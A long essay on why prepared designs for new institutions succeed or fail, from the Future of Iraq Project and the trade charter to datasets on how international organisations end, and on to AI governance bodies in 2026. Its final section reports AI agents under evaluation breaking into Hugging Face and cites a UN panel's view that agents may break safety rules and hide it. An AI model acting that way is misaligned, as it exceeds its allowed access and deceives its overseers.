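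Some of the warnings were accurate. The justice group expected criminals to kill and loot in the days after the regime fell, and in April 2003 looters stripped most of the ministries in Baghdad. The armed forces group wrote that soldiers who lost their posts would need assurances about work and training. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, and it announced payments for former soldiers only a month later, after protests.

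The State Department wrote the papers, but on 20 January 2003, two months before the invasion, President George W. Bush put the Defense Department in charge of postwar Iraq. Jay Garner, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's new planning office, met Warrick in February and recruited him. Garner later said that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told him to remove Warrick from the team. The two departments had been fighting for months over Iraqi exile politicians, whom the Pentagon trusted more than the State Department did. Paul Bremer replaced Garner in May as head of the occupation authority, only weeks after accepting the job, and so had little time to read anything.

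People still argue about whether the volumes were usable. The journalist James Fallows and others presented the project as foresight that the Pentagon had ignored. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that it had produced ideas, not a plan, and Bremer agreed, citing Ryan Crocker, a diplomat who had helped to start it. The Pentagon's defenders have the better case on this point, because the papers gave good advice but rarely settled who would do what, in what order, or with which troops or money. Some groups were also divided, most seriously over whether exiles should form a government before the war.

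Officials should not have ignored the warnings, but reading them might not have changed much. In March 2003 Bush approved a plan, presented by Pentagon officials, to keep much of the Iraqi army and use it for reconstruction. Bremer's order in May reversed it. If the occupation authority could set aside a plan that the president had approved and its own department had presented, it could easily have set aside the State Department's plan.

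### What stopped each design

| | Trade charter | Atomic energy plan | Future of Iraq Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it lose its sponsors? | Yes, Clayton and Wilcox left office | Not decisive | Yes, the State Department lost control of postwar planning |
| Did the policy window close? | Yes, as the Cold War took over | It was probably never open between Washington and Moscow | There were only two months between the change of department and the invasion |
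| Was the wrong party in charge of it? | No | Partly, because the country with the monopoly wrote the terms | Yes |
| Did the parties it depended on distrust each other? | Somewhat | Yes, and this was decisive | Yes, the two departments did |
| What did people salvage? | The GATT, at once | Limited inspections, eleven years later | Some people and ideas |

The trade charter is the only one of the three designs that earlier drafting might plausibly have saved. In the summer of 1945 Congress approved the IMF and renewed the tariff powers, and organised opposition to the ITO had not yet formed. A short charter ready that year would have had a better chance than a long one in 1949. But negotiators would have had to keep it short, and the poorer countries at Havana reasonably wanted more in it.

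More drafting would have done little for the atomic plan, because the dispute was over who had to disarm or accept inspection first. The European Defence Community stalled for a similar reason, since terms that reassured one side alarmed the other. In Iraq, the project's designers needed an agreement with the Pentagon more than they needed more volumes. If State Department and Pentagon officials had written the papers together, those who later ran the occupation would at least have known what was in them and had some reason to defend it.

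How much people could salvage from a design depended largely on whether part of it could work by itself. The tariff agreement could, and it was in force before the charter was signed. The atomic consultants had argued that inspection would fail without ownership, so nobody could adopt just one part of their plan. Inspectors eventually began work under a different bargain, in which the great powers kept their weapons. In Iraq, the most useful thing to survive was probably the participants' experience of working on the problems together. Feisal Istrabadi, an Iraqi-American lawyer who had taken part in the project, helped to draft the interim constitution that Iraq adopted in March 2004.

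## How typical are the famous cases?

Historians write about the League, Bretton Woods and the Havana charter because they were important, so these cases can't show how often governments replace a failing institution. Political scientists have tried to find out by counting every international organisation they could identify since 1815. Their figures show that governments replace organisations fairly often, but that the League is an unusual example. Nobody has counted how many of the replacements were ready in time.

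### How organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni started from the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of intergovernmental organisations, and added some that it lacked. The resulting list covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them had ceased to exist.

| How it ended | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Succession | 61 |
| Dissolution | 58 |
| Disuse | 48 |
| Merger or absorption | 40 |
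| Expiry | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

The categories add up to 217, one short of the total. If mergers count as continuity, 101 organisations, or a little under half, formally passed work on to another body.

The organisations that had ended lasted an average of 23 years, and about half of them lasted less than twenty. This average isn't a life expectancy, because it leaves out the 343 organisations still running. Of the 24 founded before 1900, eleven were still running in 2015.

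Keohane argues that institutions are easier to maintain than to construct, which wouldn't lead us to expect 61 successions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that governments may start again because some members block reform of the old body, but she leaves that idea for others to test. The Americans started again in 1787 for roughly that reason, since any one state could veto an amendment.

### Which ones die, and which get a successor

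Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model to find out what raises an organisation's risk of death. The model compares organisations that die at a given age with those that survive past it, and estimates how much each feature multiplies the risk. She ran it twice, first treating every ending as a death. The second run counted only expiry, dissolution and disuse as deaths, so an organisation with a successor counted as a survivor.

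In the second run, security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely to die as economic ones, and technical and scientific organisations about half as likely. In the first run, the difference between security and economic organisations was too small to be reliable. Security organisations therefore stand out mainly for ending without a successor, while technical organisations that end tend to be succeeded or merged. Her explanation is that a shift in power can remove the reason for an alliance, but countries still need common technical standards after a war and may only want a different organisation to set them.

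In the first run, European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. In the second, they were a little over twice as likely, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable, so much of Europe's high death rate probably came from governments reorganising their cooperation.

Organisations with more members survived better, but this is hard to interpret because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the last recorded membership, and failing organisations lose members. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one in six withdrawals preceded an organisation's death. A single country's withdrawal did not raise the risk of death, but the risk was higher when a larger share of the members left. When a regional power left, the organisation was more likely to survive, perhaps because the remaining members made reforms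 to win it back.

Wars and other shocks matter a great deal in these counts. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, sixteen were gone by 1929, including nine of the twelve European ones but only two of the nineteen technical ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, compared periods of upheaval with calmer ones:

| Period | Share of all organisations that died, per decade | Share of those under ten years old that died |
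|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35 percent | 35 percent |
| 1939–1949 | 27 percent | 55 percent |
| 1968–1978 | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| 1979–1988 | 6 percent | 5 percent |

She identified the two world wars and the end of the Cold War as shocks using a measure of how fast power was shifting between large states. She added the Great Depression and decolonisation herself, after finding in an earlier article that many organisations had died in those years, so they are weaker evidence that shocks kill organisations.

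Her case studies suggest that it also mattered whether an organisation could fund itself, which the statistics did not capture. The International Bureau of Education ran short of money in 1940 and issued postage stamps to pay for books for prisoners of war. By the end of the war it had sent out more than 600,000 books. The Bank for International Settlements, which the Bretton Woods conference wanted to close, also had its own income.

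### Do shocks matter less than staff?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found instead that wars between members, changes in the balance of power and shrinking economies did not reliably predict whether an organisation died or was replaced. They sampled 150 organisations, mostly at random, from the 534 in the latest Correlates of War list. Thirty-six had died without a successor, sixteen had been replaced and nine had joined another organisation.

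Staff size did predict whether an organisation died. Organisations with more than 50 staff had between a ninth and a quarter of the risk of smaller ones, depending on the years included. Only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's COMECON, the commission that ran the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics.

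Replacement had different causes. Governments were more likely to replace an organisation if its powers were weak (for example, if it had no means of settling disputes) or if its members voted very differently in the UN General Assembly. Treaty clauses that let members amend the treaty or withdraw had no clear effect on death or replacement. That may be because about three-quarters of the treaties have such clauses, which leaves few organisations without them to compare.

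The finding about staff is less solid than it looks. Exact staff numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed these organisations as small if older publications gave no sign of a large staff. An obscure organisation that ended long ago was therefore likely to be counted as small whatever its actual size, and this alone would produce some of the pattern. The findings on replacement are based on sixteen cases at most.

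The disagreement about shocks is also narrower than it seems. Debre and Dijkstra measured armed disputes between an organisation's own members in a given year, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looked at whole periods of upheaval. Debre and Dijkstra accept that three of their four large organisations died only after massive shocks.

The League of Nations looks untypical in both its death and its replacement. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, classed 153 organisations as major because they had many members, strong powers or at least 50 staff. By the standard list, 10 percent of these had died without a successor, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. The League was a large organisation of a kind that rarely dies, and governments replaced it even though organisations meant to keep the peace often have no successor. In a more typical succession, one technical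 body replaces another with a similar job.

### How much passes to the next institution?

A count of successions treats each one as complete, but successors often take only part of what the old body did or owned. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore scored each ending on two scales from 0 to 3, with one point for each of these:

| Rules and functions | Assets |
|---|---|
| Another institution with most of the same members took over the functions | It received some property, such as buildings, a library or archives |
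| It had a similar structure | It took on a substantial share of the staff |
| Its legal documents provided for the link | It received all the assets automatically |

The replacement of the GATT by the World Trade Organization scored 3 on both scales, and the end of the Warsaw Pact scored 0 on both. The agriculture institute in Rome scored 1 on each, because the FAO took over its functions, library and archives but not its staff.

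They scored 26 major organisations that had ended. Nine were fully replaced or absorbed, twelve were partly replaced and five were not replaced. The five were the Warsaw Pact, COMECON, the Rhineland commission, a Commonwealth air transport council and a Central American research institute. Most of the nine passed their work to a body with nearly the same members. Partial replacement was more common when the membership or the leading states changed, as they did between the League and the United Nations.

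Twenty-one of the 26 organisations had some kind of afterlife, compared with fewer than half of those in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count. One reason is that the scoring counts informal continuity. Another is that Dijkstra and colleagues chose major organisations because those were the most likely to have an afterlife, so the proportion is probably lower among small ones.

Dijkstra and colleagues also write that other institutions "quickly" fill the gaps in most cases, but they did not measure how long this took. In agriculture, it took at least six years. The scores also don't measure capacity. The handover from the International Refugee Organization to the UN refugee office scored 2 for rules and functions and 1 for assets, although the new office started with a tiny fraction of its predecessor's money. The Western European Union's handover to the European Union got the same scores.

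### Why researchers can't agree about the League

The two main datasets classify the League differently because the UN Charter doesn't mention it, while the League's closing resolution names the United Nations. Researchers have also treated similar cases inconsistently. Both datasets list the agriculture institute as replaced, although the FAO's constitution doesn't mention it either. The dataset that lists the League as replaced lists the Paris health office as dead, while the other lists the League as dead and the office as replaced.

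Dijkstra and Debre reclassified both the League and the agriculture institute from "replaced" to "dead", because their successors had a different mandate, different members and a different seat. A year later, Dijkstra and two colleagues classed both as partly replaced. The first classification was made to study when large organisations fail to survive, and the second to study what becomes of their work.

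Of the 534 organisations in the standard list, 26 percent have died if we count only those without a successor, and 37 percent if we also count those that were replaced or absorbed. Sources disagree even on simple facts about the League. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say it had 23 members left when it closed, which is hard to reconcile with newspaper reports that 34 nations voted to close it.

### What nobody has counted

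The political scientist Julia Gray divided international economic organisations into living ones, dead ones and "zombies", which keep operating without making progress on their goals. Dijkstra and Debre summarise her result as showing that only half were working. The working ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and set policy independently. Some organisations that seemed finished recovered when an interested government and a competent staff worked together.

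Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts zombie organisations as alive, because measuring how active every organisation has been over two centuries would be nearly impossible. This is reasonable, but it means her death rate understates how often institutions fail. An organisation can stop doing its job decades before she counts it as dead, if she ever does.

These studies also leave out the three facts that matter most for judging preparation:

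- Whether anyone designed the successor before the old organisation failed. The researchers recorded when organisations began and ended, not when drafting started.
- How long the gap was. A handover that took weeks and one that took six years each count as one succession.
- Whether the successor governed well. Debre and Dijkstra say themselves that survival reveals little about an organisation's quality.

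Many of the most instructive cases could not be in the data. The gold standard and the Articles of Confederation were not intergovernmental organisations. The International Trade Organization and the European Defence Community never began operating, so they could not be counted as organisations that ended.

### Plans that left no trace

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that scholars have mostly studied organisations that lasted. For example, many have explained why NATO survived the Cold War without comparing it with alliances that dissolved. This bias is probably worse for plans. A dissolved organisation leaves a treaty and usually some staff records, while an unused plan may leave only a memorandum. The unused plans people remember mostly came close to adoption or had powerful sponsors. The Future of Iraq Project would be much less famous if the occupation had gone well.

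A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose fifty institutions fail, and officials have a plan ready for twenty of them. Suppose also that plans make no difference, so governments replace 30 percent of each group. Fourteen of the twenty plans then go unused. If ten of those fourteen are lost, a historian will mistake those ten cases for cases without a plan.

| | Replaced, with a plan | Replaced, without a plan |
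|---|---|---|
| What happened | 6 of 20 (30 percent) | 9 of 30 (30 percent) |
| What the historian sees | 6 of 10 (60 percent) | 9 of 40 (22.5 percent) |

Plans now appear to make replacement more than twice as likely, although they did nothing.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because people tend to call a plan "preparation" if something came of it. The Federal Reserve Act resembled the Aldrich Plan in some ways and several older bills in others, so historians have some freedom in choosing its predecessor. Keynes's plan was as ready as White's, but it is rarely cited as an example of the value of preparation. People can also make the opposite error, as when they remember the euro rescue as pure improvisation and forget the central bank's role.

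### A better study

A better study would start from failed institutions instead of new ones. Researchers would first define failure, for example as losing half the staff or budget, or holding no full meeting for two years. They would then apply that definition to every organisation on the existing lists, including those that recovered and those that governments never replaced.

They would then search the archives of governments, secretariats and private institutes for plans written before each failure. The people judging how complete a plan was should see only documents from before the failure and not know what happened next. They would record whether the plan had a draft treaty, a budget and a powerful sponsor. The outcome would be the number of years until some body was doing the old one's main job again, along with a measure of performance suited to the field, such as how many epidemic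 reports it issued or refugees it housed. Cases with no replacement would stay in the analysis as gaps that had not yet closed.

This would be slow, and many archives are closed or lost. The 26 major organisations that Dijkstra and colleagues scored would be a manageable start, if researchers added a similar number that failed and recovered.

Even with perfect records, plans and replacements might go together without one causing the other, because strong governments can both write plans and get them adopted. Comparing fields after the same shock would help. When the League closed, the same governments had to find other institutions to take over its work on health, refugees and mandates. They were well prepared in health and badly prepared for the mandates. Differences in the governments' power can't explain much of that contrast, though differences in how much they disagreed about each field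 might.

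## What lets a prepared design gain traction?

A finished plan needs more than a crisis to be adopted. In August 1991 the Soviet Union was in crisis and had a finished plan, the New Union Treaty, but a three-day coup ended the treaty's chances. Economists and political scientists have suggested what else a plan needs, and their theories imply different patterns of success and failure.

### Ideas lying around

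The best-known argument for having plans ready is in the preface that the economist Milton Friedman added in 1982 to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He concluded that writers like him should develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians need them. If he was right, the reforms that follow a crisis should mostly come from plans that already existed.

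Elsewhere in the preface Friedman was more modest about what plans achieve. He thought that inflation, high taxes and disappointing government programmes had done more than any book to make his views respectable. As evidence he noted that Ronald Reagan won the presidency easily in 1980 on essentially the same platform with which Barry Goldwater had lost heavily in 1964. In 1962 Friedman had listed fourteen US government activities that he considered unjustified. Twenty years later the government had given up only one of them, the peacetime draft.

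For years, governments also ignored his case for floating exchange rates, according to a comment by the political scientist John Odell printed with Ikenberry's *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods* (1993). They did float their currencies in 1973, but that required no treaty, staff or budget. A new institution usually requires all three, so an idea alone is less likely to be enough to create one.

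### Three streams and two windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a fuller account in 1984, and Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews four decades of work on it. Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system at the same time:

- Problems: conditions that officials and the public come to see as something the government should fix.
- Policies: proposals that specialists draft and revise.
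- Politics: elections, interest groups and the public mood.

The streams of problems, proposals and politics run largely independently. A proposal reaches the agenda when they meet during a policy window, often because someone has been waiting for the chance to join them. Monnet did this in 1950. He had a draft, allied pressure over German steel had created a problem, and Schuman needed something to offer before the London meeting.

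Preparation matters on this account because attention can jump to a new problem quickly, while proposals take a long time to become technically workable and acceptable to specialists (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Kingdon called this process "softening". White's plan for an Inter-American Bank went through something similar. It failed, but the objections to it shaped his plan for the World Bank.

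Signé describes two changes that later researchers made to the theory. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a shock is more likely to open a window if people already care about the subject, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to use it. Herweg and colleagues then distinguished agenda windows, in which governments take up a proposal, from decision windows, in which they adopt or reject it. Vetoes and party majorities matter much more in decision windows. The International Trade Organization got through an agenda window in 1945 but never reached a vote in Congress.

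### Moments when choices count

Other political scientists start with the institution instead of the proposal. They think institutions mostly stay on their existing path except during critical junctures. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, defines these as relatively short periods when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome.

A juncture does not have to lead to change. Leaders may come close to adopting a real alternative and then go back to the old arrangement, so near misses belong in the evidence too. A juncture for one institution also need not be one for its neighbours. The end of the Second World War was a juncture for the League of Nations but hardly for the International Labour Organization, which kept its constitution and governing body.

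Capoccia and Kelemen also object to theories in which small accidents settle the outcome. In politics, powerful people usually make the choices that count at a juncture. Economists like to illustrate accidental outcomes with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers end up on one side of the road by chance. In France, though, officials imposed a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to much of Europe.

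Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates two kinds of cause that this literature tends to conflate. Permissive conditions, such as a war or a crash, loosen the usual constraints. Productive conditions, which can include a draft treaty, a sponsor or a team of experts, determine what people do with the freedom. If permissive conditions occur alone, constraints should loosen for a while and then tighten again with little change, which is roughly what happened to monetary cooperation between 1931 and 1933.

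### Victors who limit themselves

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a country does with the power it gains by winning a great war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear domination and abandonment, so the victor has to reassure them, which it does by joining institutions that limit its own freedom as well as theirs. In return, it gets rules that may continue to favour it after its lead has shrunk.

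This bargain is more likely when the victor has a large lead, because the victor then has more to trade and the others have more reason to want limits on it. It is also more likely among democracies, because they find it easier to make promises that others believe. Ikenberry therefore expects victors to have relied on institutions more in 1919 than in 1815, and most in 1945, and he finds that they did.

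The American record after the First World War complicates the claim that democracies make more credible promises. Wilson offered to bind the United States, but the Senate chose something closer to abandonment. A democracy's promise may be more credible once its ratifiers have agreed to it, but needing their agreement makes the promise harder to give.

### Why old institutions are cheap to keep

Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, explains why governments usually repair existing institutions, starting from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The laundry could dry it indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Coase showed that the two would agree to stop the soot whoever had the legal right. If the factory had the right to pollute, the laundry would pay it something between those sums to stop. But this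 works only if liability is clear, both sides have full information, and bargaining costs nothing.

None of these conditions holds between governments. Governments create institutions partly to come closer to meeting them, by setting rules about who is in breach, sharing information about what the others are doing, and having a regular place to negotiate. The first agreement takes a lot of effort, but adding each further subject takes less, and governments can trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Institutions can therefore outlast the balance of power that produced them.

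This theory implies that governments will rarely replace institutions and will often extend them. The Western European Union fits, since it enlarged an existing pact, and so does the IMF's survival after 1971. The theory does not explain as easily why governments replaced the League when they could have amended its Covenant.

Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger sort such theories by whether they emphasise interests, power or knowledge. Keohane's theory emphasises interests, realism power, and explanations that rely on experts and their ideas knowledge. All three kinds of theory can be partly true, and most of the cases contain some of each.

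### Three recent crises

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, looked for lessons in three crises outside AI. They conclude that four factors determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- Framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures.
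- Legitimate authority: whether someone can decide quickly and others accept their right to do so.
- Existing pathways: whether there are already mandates, forums or emergency procedures for carrying out decisions.
- Aligned incentives: whether enough influential people want to keep the reform once the emergency is over.

The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is their example of success. Banks failed on both sides of the Atlantic, and finance ministries and central banks stepped in with bailouts, guarantees and emergency loans. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic cooperation. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board and gave it a stronger role in overseeing the financial system. They also agreed on tougher capital rules and a scoring system that automatically places the most important banks under closer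 supervision. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis hurt many of them.

This replacement came in time, and it was the kind Keohane's theory predicts, because governments enlarged a body that already did part of the job. Chatham House also credits the fact that the harm fell on all the major economies at once, but that is only partly right, since China's economy kept growing quickly through 2009.

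In May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A lone researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, building on its new national cybersecurity centre. Chatham House says that little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. The speed of the fix probably contributed too, since governments had little time to feel the need for a treaty.

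The study cites COVID-19 as a warning. Countries recorded more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow its advice. Governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO members later adopted leaves important commitments vague or voluntary, including those on sharing vaccines.

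Central banks could lend their own money in 2008 without asking other governments. The World Health Organization had no comparable power in 2020, although it had a staff, a legal mandate and emergency procedures, so the existence of an institution cannot explain why the two crises went so differently. The European Central Bank in 2010 and the Bank for International Settlements in 1931 also differed in their power to lend.

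Later, the study lists the four factors slightly differently: equal harm to everyone, existing capacity, agreement about causes, and concentrated authority. Equal harm is a weaker condition than aligned incentives. The crisis of 1931 hurt nearly every central bank, yet those with spare gold held on to it. Three cases also cannot show which condition mattered most, because 2008 had nearly all of them and the pandemic had hardly any.

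### Sixteen cases compared

The table grades sixteen designs on seven conditions. "Text before trigger" means the main parties had agreed on a text before the event that made leaders willing to act. For 1940s plans, "partly" means they agreed on it during the war. "Parts work alone" means some of the design could operate without the rest. The grade for shared diagnosis is based on what the main parties, at the time they had to decide, believed had gone wrong. A dash means the condition does not apply.

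| Case | Text before trigger | Sponsor able to pay | Ratifiers involved early | Interim body | Parts work alone | Shared diagnosis | Staff and functions carried over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, 1789 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Used |
| Emergency currency, 1914 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Used |
| United Nations, 1945 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Used |
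| IMF, 1947 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | Used |
| World Health Organization, 1948 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Used |
| GATT, 1948 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Used |
| Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Used |
| Euro rescue fund, 2010 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Used |
| League of Nations in the US Senate, 1920 | No | Yes | No | – | No | No | – | Rejected |
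| Crisis fund at the BIS, 1931 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Unused |
| Supervision of the mandates, 1946 | Partly | – | – | No | No | No | No | Late |
| Atomic energy authority, 1946–48 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | – | Unused |
| International Trade Organization, 1950 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | – | Unused |
| European Defence Community, 1954 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | – | Rejected |
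| Soviet Union Treaty, 1991 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Unused |
| Future of Iraq Project, 2003 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Unused |

Having a fully agreed text before the trigger is the condition closest to what people usually mean by preparation, and it is the rarest. Only the American emergency currency met it, and that was a domestic law. Most of the other successful designs took shape after the trigger, while leaders were still willing to act. The table therefore cannot show whether agreeing on a treaty years ahead would work, because almost nobody has done it.

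All eight designs that went into use had a sponsor able to pay, but so did five of the others. The two that clearly lacked one, the BIS fund and the Union Treaty, both failed. A sponsor able to pay therefore looks nearly necessary, but it is not sufficient. Staff and functions carried over, or would have, whether or not the design went into use. This continuity seems to affect how well a handover goes more than whether it happens.

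Interim bodies are more common among the successes, but this is partly because governments usually set one up after signing an agreement. Their clearest benefit is that work can start sooner, as when the interim health commission coordinated the response to cholera in Egypt.

None of the eight failed designs had its ratifiers fully involved early. Three designs succeeded without involving them, though two of the three then waited more than a year for ratification. Odell's account of how Bretton Woods passed Congress is the best evidence that working to win over ratifiers helps. In March 1945 the chairman of the House banking committee told Morgenthau that most of its members opposed the bill. The Treasury hired a publicity specialist, helped journalists write articles and radio scripts, and accepted minor amendments. A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million shops. By mid-May most of the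 letters reaching Congress favoured the bill, and it passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote. The approaching end of the war must also have helped.

The two remaining conditions separate the successes from the failures well. The first is that parts of the design could work alone. This was true of seven of the eight successes, but among the failures it was clearly true only of the trade charter, whose tariff agreement survived. The second is a shared diagnosis of the problem, which was at least partly present in every success and absent from every failure.

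Such a perfect split is suspicious. Anyone who grades these cases knows how they ended and can easily find a shared diagnosis wherever governments later agreed. The cases are also famous, and several come from the same decade and had the same sponsor.

### The pairs that carry the argument

Pairs of cases that differ in only a few ways are better evidence than the totals. The best pair is the GATT and the trade charter. Many of the same officials prepared both, so differences in American power or the drafters' skill cannot explain why their outcomes differed. But the GATT was narrower in scope, could operate on its own and did not need a new vote in Congress, and it is unclear from this pair which of these advantages mattered most.

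The same six countries signed the coal and steel treaty and the defence treaty, but the treaties differed in what France had to give up and in how long the reason for acting lasted. The old Ruhr controls were still unpopular when parliaments voted on the first treaty, while the fear behind the European army had faded by the time of the vote on the second.

Trade and money in the 1940s are a less clean comparison. Ikenberry points out that Britain and the United States quarrelled over trade but agreed on money. In the summer of 1941 the State Department asked Britain to give up its preferential tariffs within the empire in return for war supplies. Keynes objected to "an ironclad formula from the Nineteenth Century". British officials later discussed monetary rules with the US Treasury, whose economists already shared most of their views, including that the rules should leave governments free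 to pursue full employment.

They had formed these views from the experience of the 1930s. The gold standard and uncontrolled currency changes had both failed within living memory, so few respectable alternatives remained. After 1918, by contrast, most governments had wanted to return to the automatic system they remembered. Failed alternatives are a useful sign of a shared diagnosis because a historian can observe them without knowing whether governments later agreed.

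In another comment printed with Ikenberry's essay, the historian L. S. Pressnell disputes the contrast and dates the real deadlock over trade about two years later. In the autumn of 1943 British and American experts also agreed on principles for trade, but politicians on both sides then gave way to farmers and other pressure groups. If he is right, experts shared a diagnosis in both fields, but it produced a working institution only where fewer organised interests had something to lose. Agreement among experts may not be enough, then, unless the people who can block the plan also agree or don't care much.

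Health and the mandates in 1946 differed in both the interim body and the level of agreement, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. The panics of 1907 and 1914 are the best comparison for judging the effect of preparation itself, because the country and most of its banking system were the same, but the emergency law was in place only for the second. The main complication is that the stock exchange also closed in 1914.

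### Could power explain all of it?

A realist could replace the whole table with one column showing whether every party able to block the design wanted it. In the successful cases, they all did. Among the failures, the Soviet Union could block the atomic plan, the French Assembly the European army, Congress the trade charter, and central banks with gold the BIS fund. On this view, people call it a "shared diagnosis" when the interests of the strong happen to coincide, and a prepared text records those interests.

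Bretton Woods supports the realist view more than its reputation suggests. Britain depended on American supplies during the war, and the United States used that dependence to press for changes in British trade policy. Pressnell writes that for almost a year after the conference Keynes was unsure whether Britain should accept the agreement he had helped negotiate. The government avoided a separate debate on the agreement, and Parliament approved it in December 1945 together with the American loan, which members liked even less but could hardly refuse. Ikenberry, who thinks ideas mattered a great deal, accepts that power is probably enough to explain why the postwar economy was open instead of divided into blocs.

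But several open systems would have suited the United States, and its officials disagreed about which to build. The State Department wanted something close to nineteenth-century free trade, while the Treasury wanted managed currencies and room for full-employment policies. American power was the same whichever department led the talks. To predict the result from American interests, a realist first has to say which officials' version of those interests counts, and that depended partly on who had a workable plan that Britain could accept.

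Officials from weaker countries also supplied designs that the strongest country then backed, as Monnet did in 1950 and Britain's James Meade did in the trade talks. If strong countries could simply impose their wishes, American officials would have had less reason to make the concessions Ikenberry emphasises, such as letting other countries hold a majority of the Fund's votes.

The one-column explanation is also hard to test, because people usually don't learn that a party is willing to block a design until it does so. In March 1945 the House banking committee seemed willing to block one, and a few months later it no longer did, although power had not shifted in between. The realist's case is strongest where the parties' minimum terms did not overlap, as with atomic energy.

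Strong governments have sometimes got what they wanted without a prepared design, and these are the hardest cases for the view that such designs matter. But in two of them, the Western European Union and the euro fund, governments relied on existing institutions. NATO is the best example of the improvisation that Engelsberg Ideas describes, but it also relied on what already existed, because it extended to North America the kind of promise that five European countries had made to one another in 1948.

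## Which institutions and designs for governing AI exist in late 2026?

In 2010 the euro countries could improvise a rescue fund over a weekend because they already had a working central bank. Governments responding to an AI disaster in December 2026 would have less to build on. They have a United Nations advisory panel, government teams that mostly need a company's consent to test its models, a European law that is partly in force, and a new organisation in Shanghai that has not fully opened.

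Some of these institutions faced a test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

### A UN panel that can publish but not inspect

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created a panel of 40 scientific experts and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue was due to open in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

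The panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, about two months after the breach. It could respond that quickly because it already existed. Its members first met in March 2026, more than six months after the resolution that established it, so if governments had created a panel in response to the breach, it might not have met until 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations for the breach. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that companies' current training methods can give agents unintended goals, leading them to deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident does not guarantee that incidents involving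 more capable systems can be stopped.

The two explanations call for different institutions, because ordinary auditors could find poor security, but finding a fault in training requires someone to examine models while companies are still building them. Every successful design of the past had a shared diagnosis, at least in part, and the panel is best placed to supply one for AI. But it has no power to enter a laboratory or demand documents, and its authority depends on governments trusting its science. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies wither when they lose the balance between scientific independence and political support.

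### Testers who need an invitation

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed ten countries and the EU's AI Office, but not China, as members of an international network of these institutes.

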